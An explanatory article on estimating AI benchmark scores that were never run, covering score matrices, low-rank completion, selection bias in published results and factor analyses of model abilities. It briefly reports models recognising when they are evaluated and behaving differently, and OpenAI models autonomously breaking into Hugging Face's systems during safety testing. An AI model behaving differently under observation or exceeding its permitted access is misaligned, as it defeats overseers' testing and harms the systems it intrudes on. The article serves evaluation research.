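# Predicting AI evaluation results that were never run

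## What an unrun evaluation is and what scores can say about it

Researchers compare AI models using standardised tests, but no model has been run on all of them. Predicting an unrun evaluation means estimating how a model would have scored on a test it was never given, using its results on other tests and the results of other models. This can work because results on different tests tend to be correlated. A model that does well in competition mathematics usually does well in programming too, so a score in one helps predict the other.

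A developer, regulator or customer who has twenty scores for a model but lacks the twenty-first must decide whether to run the missing test or settle for an estimate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains a similar decision. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign the code commit to running light, often automated evaluations throughout a model's life, and to using the results to help decide whether to widen or deepen the assessment. They also commit to a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, however reassuring the light tests were.

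### Models, benchmarks and the score matrix

A *model* here means one version of a trained AI system, run under particular settings. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a rule for marking them. The *score* is usually the share of items the model passes, given as a fraction between 0 and 1 or as points out of 100, though a few benchmarks use ratings with no fixed maximum, like chess ratings. An *evaluation*, in the narrow sense most relevant here, is one run of one benchmark on one model.

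A *score matrix* is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, in which each cell either holds a score or is empty. Most cells are empty. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) notes that leaderboards (public rankings of models) rarely run every model on every benchmark. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), the Microsoft researchers Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled such a matrix from public reports in May 2026 to use with BenchPress, their method for filling in the missing scores. The matrix covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Even after dropping the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, they had scores for only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells, or 23.3%.

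Gaps are more common in some subjects than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared the results that developers had published for seven well-known models. Almost all reported capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. Most results were missing for benchmarks of security, fairness, truthfulness and manipulation, and only one of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of these benchmarks.

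### Why the cells are empty

Cost is the most obvious reason an evaluation goes unrun. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected prices for single evaluations. At the low end, one agent's pass through the data-analysis tasks of ScienceAgentBench can cost 19 cents. (An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as browsing or running code.) Near the top, one pass through PaperBench, where the agent has to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Because agents perform differently from one run to the next, a single pass may not be enough, and eight passes through PaperBench would cost more than $75,000. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 evaluating nine models on nine benchmarks. They found no earlier results for any of their models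 on one of those benchmarks, AssistantBench, which tests web assistance.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for access, especially before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes external evaluators who can often query a model but not examine its internals, who receive little technical information, and who have days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share one connection with a usage cap, which they reach before finishing a large evaluation.

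Sometimes a test was run but its result is not public. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 out of 30 AI agents disclose no internal safety results, and that 23 of the 30 have no data from third-party testing. Developers withhold some results deliberately, and probably rightly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* generally recommends publishing high-level findings, but warns that a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat may be too sensitive to release. A secret result and an unrun test look identical in the public table, but a researcher could in principle get the secret result by asking whoever holds it.

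Running a test can also do damage. Axios reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Even building a test can involve dangerous material. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a properly hard cybersecurity benchmark would require buying knowledge of unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

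Other cells are empty simply because the benchmark is newer than the model. The matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos includes both GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition whose questions did not exist when OpenAI released that model. Testing an old model on a new benchmark costs money and interests few people, so older and newer models often have scores on different sets of benchmarks.

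### Three inferences and three targets

The difficulty of predicting a missing score varies a good deal. The easiest case is a benchmark that someone has partly run. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, drawn at random from a benchmark of 1,000, and got 70 right. Its estimated full score is 70%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling mistake) of about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Knowing which questions are hard, and how other models answered them, can reduce that error, but the main evidence is still the model's own answers on the same benchmark.

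*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that have answered at least one of a benchmark's items and models that have answered none. If a model has answered none, the estimate has to come from its results on other benchmarks and from other models' results on this one. This assumes that the relation between benchmarks seen in other models also holds for the new model. More data on other models will show that relation more precisely, but cannot confirm that the new model follows it.

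The hardest scores to predict are those of a model stronger than any yet tested. When other scores are missing, the model often falls between weaker and stronger models with known scores, so the forecaster can interpolate. For a model beyond the frontier, the forecaster has to extrapolate from weaker models. If every existing model scores between 0 and 2 on a very hard test, those scores are little help in predicting the next model's score.

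What a test measures matters as much as which of these inferences it calls for. *Ordinary capability* covers what a model can do in areas such as mathematics, coding and science. *Dangerous capability* covers skills that could enable severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the ability to aid in cyberattacks as an example. Charnock and colleagues distinguish false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability, from false positives, where they overestimate it. False negatives can have worse consequences. An estimate that is five points too low in mathematics may lead a customer to choose the wrong product, but the same error on a hacking test could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needed.

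*Safety behaviour* is what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth or deceives its user. The premise of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) is that models differ in how safely they behave, and these differences need not match differences in skill. Two models may be equally able to explain how to make a poison, but one explains it and the other declines because their developers trained them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may then act differently than they would in real use, so even a test that has been run may not reliably predict their behaviour.

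Any of the three inferences can be applied to any of the three targets, and success with one combination is weak evidence of success with another. A method may be excellent at filling in missing coding scores for existing models but of very little use for predicting how often next year's strongest model will deceive people.

### An example to check by hand

Take three invented models and three invented benchmarks, with scores out of 100.

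| | Maths | Coding | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Model C | 30 | 45 | not run |

Each of Model B's scores is twice Model A's. Model C's maths and coding scores are 1.5 times Model A's. If that ratio also holds for hacking, Model C's missing score is 1.5 × 40 = 60. This is the simplest form of *matrix completion*, which uses a pattern in the known cells to fill in the empty ones.

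With 60 filled in, the whole table follows from one pattern, (20, 30, 40), and one multiplier for each model (1, 2 and 1.5). A matrix that needs only one such pattern has *rank* one, and a matrix that needs mixtures of two patterns has rank two. A "low-rank" matrix needs only a few patterns, though real scores contain noise, so a few patterns can reproduce them only approximately. As a table grows, the number of cells grows faster than the number of values needed to determine them. A rank-one table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks has 11,172 cells but depends on just 216 free numbers (84 + 133 − 1), which is why a table with most of its cells empty may still hold enough information to fill them.

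The multipliers 1, 2 and 1.5 are the values of a *latent factor*, an unmeasured quantity that the analyst infers from scores that vary together. Calling it "general ability" is an interpretation that the arithmetic doesn't establish. Its units are also arbitrary, because doubling every multiplier and halving every number in the pattern gives the same table.

Suppose someone then runs the hacking test on Model C, and it scores 75. The *residual*, the observed score minus the predicted one, is 75 − 60 = +15. The table no longer has rank one, because Model C's row is now 1.5 times Model A's plus (0, 0, 15), an extra pattern needed for a single cell.

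*Correlation* measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages for maths and hacking are 30 and 65, so the three models' deviations from average are −10, 10 and 0 in maths and −25, 15 and 10 in hacking. Multiplying the deviations in pairs and adding the products gives 250 + 150 + 0 = 400. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(200 × 950) ≈ 436, gives a correlation of 0.92. Three models are far too few to establish anything, but a correlation of 0.92 would look impressive in a real study, even though the prediction for the one model whose score was in doubt was off by 15 points.

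A fourth model with 60 in maths would have a multiplier of 3, and the pattern would give it 120 out of 100 in hacking. To avoid this, analysts often convert scores to *logits*. For a score s between 0 and 1, the logit is log(s/(1−s)), with the natural logarithm. A score of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 1.39 and 0.99 becomes 4.60, and converting back always gives a score between 0 and 1. The logit also spreads out scores near the top and bottom of the scale. Going from 50 to 55 points adds 0.20 to the logit, while going from 94 to 99 adds 1.84, which seems fair, since the latter cuts the failures from six in a hundred to one. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 have no finite logit, so analysts first move them slightly inwards. Whether scores are low-rank depends on the scale used. The completed table above has rank one in points but not in logits.

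### Shared patterns and single exceptions

Model C's extra 15 points illustrate the central difficulty. Predictions rely on what models have in common, but people very often run safety tests to find out what one model does differently. Suppose a developer had decided to add safeguards to any model scoring above 70 on hacking. Based on the estimate of 60, the developer would not have added them to Model C. The developer could not have detected the error from the other eight cells, because they are the same whether Model C's true score is 60 or 75.

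A bigger table would not necessarily help. Among 84 models, one model's peculiarity barely changes the correlation between two columns, and a low-rank fit will tend to treat it as noise. That is right for many purposes, such as choosing a coding assistant, where someone needs to know only roughly where each model stands and can tolerate an occasional error. Prediction may also work for dangerous capabilities if they closely track general ability and the exceptions are small. Whether those conditions hold is an empirical question that high average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks does not settle.

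Even an accurate prediction gives only the score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can also show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test data before. Two models that score 75 on a hacking benchmark may have broken into different kinds of systems, and someone deciding what to defend would need to know which ones.

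## Assembling the score matrix and reading its gaps

The methods in the following sections all start from a score matrix, and the choices made in assembling it affect both the predictions and how accurate they appear. The BenchPress matrix is a useful example because Zeng and Papailiopoulos published each step of assembling it along with the data.

### From web pages to a matrix

The researchers began with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each one, they collected scores from the release announcement, the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and risks), the technical report and the model's Hugging Face page. Developers usually compare a new model with its competitors in these documents, so the researchers also searched the documents of every competitor they found, until no new models appeared. They filled some of the remaining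 gaps with scores from six public leaderboards.

When sources gave different scores for the same cell, Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the release announcement, then the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face page and finally the leaderboards. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, they kept the score of 100 from OpenAI's announcement and stored the 99 from a model card as an alternative. This rule is consistent, but it favors developers' own figures, which may be optimistic, over leaderboard scores.

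The raw matrix had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells. Some rows were the same model at different settings, such as reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering), and some columns were versions of the same benchmark. The researchers kept one setting per model, typically the one its developer emphasised, and one column per benchmark family, which left 181 models and 304 benchmarks. They then dropped every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with fewer than 8. They had to repeat this until nothing changed, because dropping a benchmark can push a model below 15. Stricter minimums give a fuller but smaller matrix:

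| Minimum per model | Minimum per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (raw) | none (raw) | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Several of the stricter filters also gave smaller prediction errors. But the researchers tested each filter only on the scores it kept, so some of that improvement may come from discarding scores that were hard to predict. Strict filtering favours well-known models and popular benchmarks, and would remove a hacking test with results for only five models.

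Collecting more data doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. By August 2026 the raw collection had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks, and the same filter produced a matrix of 129 by 253 with only 15.0% of its cells filled.

### Why near-duplicates flatter a method

To test a prediction method, researchers hide some known scores and see how closely the method recovers them. Suppose the matrix contains one model twice, at high and at medium reasoning effort. A method can then recover a hidden high-effort score by roughly copying the medium-effort one. If 40% of the hidden scores have a twin like this, and the typical error is 1 point for those and 5 points for the rest, the average error will be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 points. The typical error for a new model with no twin will still be 5 points.

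Duplicate columns have the same effect, and they can also make the matrix seem to have a lower rank than it would if each column measured something new. Merging benchmark families doesn't remove every duplicate. The BenchPress matrix still has two columns for LongFact, a test of false statements in long answers, and their scores have a correlation of 0.997. Predicting one from the other is legitimate if only one has been run, but success there isn't evidence that maths scores predict hacking scores.

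Duplicate benchmarks also distort rankings. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, then added complete copies of existing columns. When every column had equal weight, the copies moved models 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut this to 0.63. This weighting could backfire when models had scores on different benchmarks within a similar group, so Lin and Lin recommend calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks on which it has reported scores.

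### Two other collections

HELM is a public leaderboard of many models tested in one framework, so it has relatively few gaps. Helm and colleagues (the shared name is a coincidence) took 93 models from it that had results on all 18 tasks they studied.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a repository that accepts results from any source, including papers, leaderboards and log files. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Even if each belonged to a different cell, 200,000 results would fill only about 0.4% of a matrix of those models and benchmarks.

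Helm and colleagues examined the part of the repository that has results for individual items, which then covered 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of model-benchmark combinations had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. Comparing two such models requires a third model that shares a benchmark with each, or a longer chain of models, and every link adds error.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied their own filter to both collections. HELM produced an 83 by 207 matrix with 57% of its cells filled, and Every Eval Ever produced a 653 by 498 matrix with 7.7% filled.

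### Different measurements under one heading

Two scores in the same column may not be comparable. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The difference came from the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers. They also reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official record gave Pythia, an open model, zeros because its answers had come back empty. When run locally, Pythia produced answers and got a few right, so the official zeros reflected a technical fault and did not measure its ability.

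With agents, the harness (the software around the model) can matter even more. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching harnesses substantially raised one Claude Opus model's accuracy and lowered another's. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) deals with this by giving each combination of model and harness its own row, and it has results for all 16 combinations on all 54 benchmark metrics. But rows that share a model may be near-duplicates.

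Scores also depend on *elicitation*, which is how hard testers work to get a model's best performance, for example through better prompts, more tools or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Scores on dangerous-capability tests also depend on whether the developer's safeguards were on. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30, but if it could solve the refused tasks at the same rate, it would score 50 without safeguards. The 30 is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user could get from the model, and the 50 of what someone who bypassed the safeguards could get. A column that mixes the two kinds of score doesn't consistently measure either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list settings for each score, including reasoning effort, harness and tool use, but not safeguards.

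Scores can rarely be checked against a second source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs in its collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, and developers rarely gave the settings needed to explain such differences. A score that appears in several reports may also have been measured only once. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) and found that 22 had copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while only 8 had rerun the competing models under one setup.

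Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept this variation because they want to know roughly where a model stands, and requiring identical conditions would leave too few scores. They note that a score can shift by 1 to 3 points between runs from random variation alone, and by more than 5 when the harness changes. A prediction that misses by 3 points may therefore be about as close to the reported score as a second run would be.

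### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is *contaminated* for a model that saw its questions during training. How much this harms predictions depends on whether other models saw them too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on one scale using

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the inverse of the logit. If contamination raises every model's score, the fit can absorb most of the effect by treating the benchmark as easier.

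Contamination of a single model is harder to absorb. A model with C = 0 should score 50% on each of five benchmarks with D = 0 and α = 1. If contamination raises one of those scores to 80%, the best fit gives the model an expected score of (4 × 50 + 80)/5 = 56% on every benchmark, which corresponds to C = 0.24. The forecaster would then predict 56% instead of 50% on an equally difficult hacking test whose questions the model had never seen.

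Ho and colleagues looked for inflation of this kind by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with those on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the average model, but the test covered only 19 recent benchmarks and could not separate contamination from selective reporting or deliberate training for a benchmark. An average over models could also hide a large effect on one of them.

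### Why it matters which scores are missing

The standard mathematical guarantees for matrix completion assume that every cell is equally likely to be filled. Under this assumption, the known scores are a fair sample of all the scores, and a method's error on known scores hidden from it is a fair guide to its error on the empty cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their matrix violates this assumption, because popular models and benchmarks are over-represented.

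That imbalance is manageable if it depends only on things the analyst can see, such as a model's developer or release date. Scores that are *missing not at random*, meaning that whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, are much harder to deal with. Suppose ten models would score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, but developers publish only scores of 60 or more. The five published scores would have a mean of 80, while the mean for all ten models is 55.

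The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem. If an analyst hides each published score in turn and predicts it from the mean of the other four, the median error is 12.5 points, but predicting 80 for each of the five unpublished scores gives a median error of 50 points.

For dangerous capabilities, the bias could easily be in the opposite direction. A developer might publish a low hacking score to reassure people but withhold a high one. Predictions based on the published scores would then make other models look safer than they are.

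### Corrections and their assumptions

One approach is to predict the missing scores from the same models' results on other benchmarks. This assumes that, among models with the same other results, publication doesn't depend on the missing score. If all ten models in the example also had a published score on a second test, always exactly half their score on the first, a line through the five complete pairs would recover the five missing scores exactly. Real scores are noisier, and among models expected to score about 60, those that did better are more likely to have published results, which pulls the fitted line upwards.

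*Inverse-probability weighting* gives more weight to results that were less likely to be published. A score with a 25% chance of publication gets a weight of four. The method assumes that the analyst can estimate these chances from recorded information and that none of them is zero. In the example, scores below 60 are never published, so there are none to weight.

Heckman's selection model, which economists have used since 1979, estimates the score and its chance of publication together. It allows for unobserved influences that affect both, with a correlation ρ between them. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, gives the average published score as

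f(x) + ρσλ,

where f(x) is the average before selection, σ is here the standard deviation of the scores around f(x), and λ grows as publication becomes less likely. For a score with a 50% chance of publication, λ is about 0.80. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10 points, published scores would be 4 points too high on average. At a 10% chance, λ is about 1.75 and the excess nearly 9 points.

To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs an *instrument*, something that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. In Howe's simulations with strong selection, ordinary 90% intervals contained 64.4% of true values in the under-sampled region. Weighting by the exact probabilities reduced this to 43.1%. The Heckman correction raised it to 88.9% with an instrument, but without one the corrected intervals contained only 40.3%. When Howe fitted the model to public benchmark tables, where no instrument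 was available, 8 of 13 fits failed, putting ρ at its limit of 1 or −1. Conference page limits and dataset release dates might serve as instruments, but for now this correction isn't dependable for benchmark scores.

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate bounds that are wide but contain the true mean. In the example, the five missing scores must each lie between 0 and 100, so the true mean is between 40 and 90. If the analyst knows that developers publish every score of 60 or above, the upper bound falls to 70.

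The most reliable remedy is to run the evaluations for a random sample of the empty cells. The results show directly how the missing scores differ from the published ones, and the analyst only has to assume that every sampled evaluation was run and reported, whatever the result.

### Which dangerous-capability and safety results are public

Only one of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress matrix is labelled as a safety test, the safety score from a collection called OLMES. The matrix also includes CyberGym, which tests agents on real software vulnerabilities, and several measures of truthfulness. Ho and colleagues include Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but most models' scores on it are low and close together.

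Broader data exist for safety behaviour, where *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers eight benchmarks across 192 models. Independent reporting is also relatively common. Reuel and colleagues found that 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came only from the developer, compared with 15.1% on agentic benchmarks.

For leading models, coverage depends on the measurement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists reported results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Phi-4. But for the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards over 100 attempts, it has reported figures only for Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and uses estimates for the others. In all, 13 of the 70 values underlying its comparison are estimates. Anyone adding its data to a score matrix should leave the estimated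 cells empty, since a prediction method would otherwise treat the estimates as measurements.

Chemical and biological results are harder to combine. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differed considerably in how they reported these tests, some of which use private questions. If a developer gives a private test only to its own models, the scores cannot show how another company's model would do. The paper recommends that developers who cannot publish the details share them with an independent party, who could publicly confirm that the elicitation was sound.

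## Testing how many separate abilities the scores reflect

Matrix completion works only if a few patterns account for most of the scores. To check this, researchers have borrowed techniques from the study of human intelligence, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In AI models, they almost always find one dominant pattern, in which models that do well on one test tend to do well on nearly all the others. They disagree about what remains, with counts of separate abilities ranging from one to eight. Much of the disagreement comes from how they chose their models and counted the abilities.

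### Components and factors

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits a complete table into rank-one patterns, like the (20, 30, 40) of the earlier example. The patterns come in order, each accounting for as much of the remaining variation as a single pattern can. Analysts usually subtract each benchmark's average first, so that the patterns describe how models differ rather than how hard the benchmarks are. SVD after this step is called *principal component analysis* (PCA). Each pattern is a *component*, a benchmark's weight in it is its *loading*, and the variance it accounts for is its *eigenvalue*. If every benchmark is also rescaled to a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

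Suppose three benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.5 with the other two. The eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the largest component accounts for two-thirds of the variance. But a component is a weighted sum of scores, so it includes whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, such as its question format or mistakes in its answer key, as well as what the benchmarks have in common.

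*Common-factor analysis* separates the two. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes its basic equation as

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f is its position on a few common factors, L holds the loadings, and e is the part of each score that belongs to that benchmark alone, including measurement error. In the example, one factor with a loading of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 on every benchmark reproduces all the correlations, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. The factor accounts for half of each benchmark's variance and e for the other half. Nobody can predict that other half from the other benchmarks, however many models they have data on.

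The same three benchmarks therefore yield a component that explains 67% of the total variance, and a factor that explains 50% of the total variance but 100% of the *common* variance. Published studies use all three kinds of percentage, so a study that reports 75% hasn't necessarily found a stronger general ability than one that reports 66%.

### Deciding how many to keep

A table of random numbers also has a largest component, because unrelated columns correlate slightly by chance, especially when there are few models. In *parallel analysis*, the analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, typically the 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the test to 96 model configurations that all had scores on the same 12 benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was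 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

Parallel analysis makes small factors hard to detect when one factor is very large. Zhu's eigenvalues had to add up to 12, and the largest left only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second factor would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass.

A more direct test is to predict hidden scores using one pattern, then two, then three, and see which number of patterns, called the rank, gives the smallest error. Using too few patterns misses real differences between models, while using too many fits the noise. In the BenchPress matrix, one pattern requires estimating 216 free numbers, two require 430, and three require 642, all from the same 2,604 noisy scores. The best rank is the number of patterns the data can support, which may be smaller than the number of abilities the models have.

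When Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran this test, they got the smallest error with two patterns, both in points and in logits. They also got the smallest error in logits with two patterns when they predicted the scores of a group of newer models using patterns learned only from older ones.

Their other evidence for two components is weaker than it sounds. They ran SVD on four submatrices with no empty cells and found that two components accounted for 91% to 98% of the variance in each. But the submatrices ranged from 4 benchmarks with 42 models to 13 benchmarks with 6 models. After subtracting the averages, six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so the top two components would account for at least 40% of the variance whatever the scores were. With four benchmarks, the minimum is 50%. The largest component alone accounted for 78% to 90%, which is good evidence of one strong pattern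 but weaker evidence about whether there are exactly two.

### What the factors consist of

All 133 BenchPress benchmarks load on the larger factor in the same direction. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank highest on it, and small or old models rank lowest. The shared direction is partly a result of the method, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the loadings after filling the empty cells with a two-pattern method. However, 131 of the benchmarks also correlated positively with the factor when they used only reported scores. The matrix's single safety score had one of the five weakest loadings.

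The smaller factor separates benchmarks of coding and long documents from benchmarks of web search and competition maths. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score above GPT-5.5 on it. CyberGym, which tests agents on software vulnerabilities, falls near the search and maths end.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) also found a pattern that general ability didn't explain, in a different collection of scores. The largest component accounted for about half of the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that contributed most to it. Another component was on the borderline of passing parallel analysis. Burnham first interpreted it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths, before a colleague pointed out that it distinguished Claude models from others. The five highest-scoring models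 on it were all from Anthropic and the five lowest all from OpenAI. A forecaster who used only general ability would therefore tend to make the same kind of mistake about every model from one developer.

Earlier studies looked for the kinds of ability that psychologists distinguish in people. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Tests of social bias and truthfulness fell under reasoning. With barely more models than tasks, the factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.90. But a second analysis better suited to small samples produced similar groups.

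Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left, with scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath a general one, but could not fit a sensible model with all four. Parallel analysis favoured a single factor, which also fitted badly. They got an acceptable fit only after adding a factor for knowledge and reading, and allowing extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the study as finding 85%, but that isn't the figure in the paper.)

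Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AI Cartography*, using individual answers from over 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures for the underlying abilities and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure scored 0.95 at telling passes from failures in held-out answers, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

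That improvement isn't available to someone predicting a benchmark that has not been run, because a model's position on a benchmark's own factor can only be estimated from its answers to that benchmark. The benchmark labels also did not fully explain the remaining structure. Flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the items between benchmarks, and under every structure some items were more closely related than the structure allowed.

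Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of economically useful work, including GDPval, measure something that academic benchmarks do not. In parallel analysis, the four formed no factor of their own. But when Zhu held out each one and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks, a three-factor summary accounted for 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for a simple average. This advantage wasn't specific to economic work, since it was about as large for the other eight benchmarks. It also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Even so, a factor too small to pass parallel analysis can evidently improve prediction.

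### Why the counts disagree

Two further studies found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three passed parallel analysis. It used three for its predictions, though two, or more than three, sometimes worked better.

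| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Basis for the number | Factors | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | fit balanced against simplicity | 3 | 33% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | acceptable fit | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% of total variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of total variance |
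| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1 | 74.5% of common variance, with three factors extracted |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | error on hidden scores | 2 | 78–90% of total variance, in full submatrices |

Some of the differences come from the method. Large samples lower the threshold in parallel analysis, which helps explain why Kearns, with thousands of models, could keep five factors. In a study that Zhu cites, Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight factors, the highest count.

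The scale of the scores also affects how dominant the largest factor is, but not in a consistent direction. When Kearns converted scores to a version of the logit that allows for guessing, the analysis found two factors of similar size instead of one dominant factor, with 41% and 37% of the common variance. In Zhu's data, switching to logits raised the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

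The choice of models can have just as large an effect. Many entries on the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used are modified copies of a few base models, so its thousands of rows provide much less independent evidence than thousands of unrelated models would. Zhu's 96 rows included some models at several settings. Keeping one row per model removed only seven rows from the complete table but raised the largest factor's share by 16 points, to 90.2%, so that share is not a precise measurement.

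A study can also find only the abilities its benchmarks test. Burnell and colleagues included several tests of next-word prediction, which formed their own factor, while Ilić and Gignac included none. At least two benchmarks must share a factor for it to count as common. The BenchPress matrix has only one safety column, so anything distinctive about safety would end up in that column's e, mixed with noise. Finding two factors in this matrix is therefore not evidence that safety behaviour follows from those two.

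### How the spread of ability changes a correlation

Even with the same benchmarks and method, a group of models that varies more in ability will produce a stronger general factor. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks equals its ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across the models, the scores on each benchmark have a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The two sets of scores share only the ability, so their correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. If the models are closer in ability, with a variance of 1, the correlation falls to 1/2 = 0.5, although the benchmarks still measure a single ability with the same amount of noise.

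With twelve such benchmarks, the largest component would account for 91% of the variance in the varied group and 54% in the similar group. An analyst could easily conclude that the similar models have more separate abilities, even though they have exactly one.

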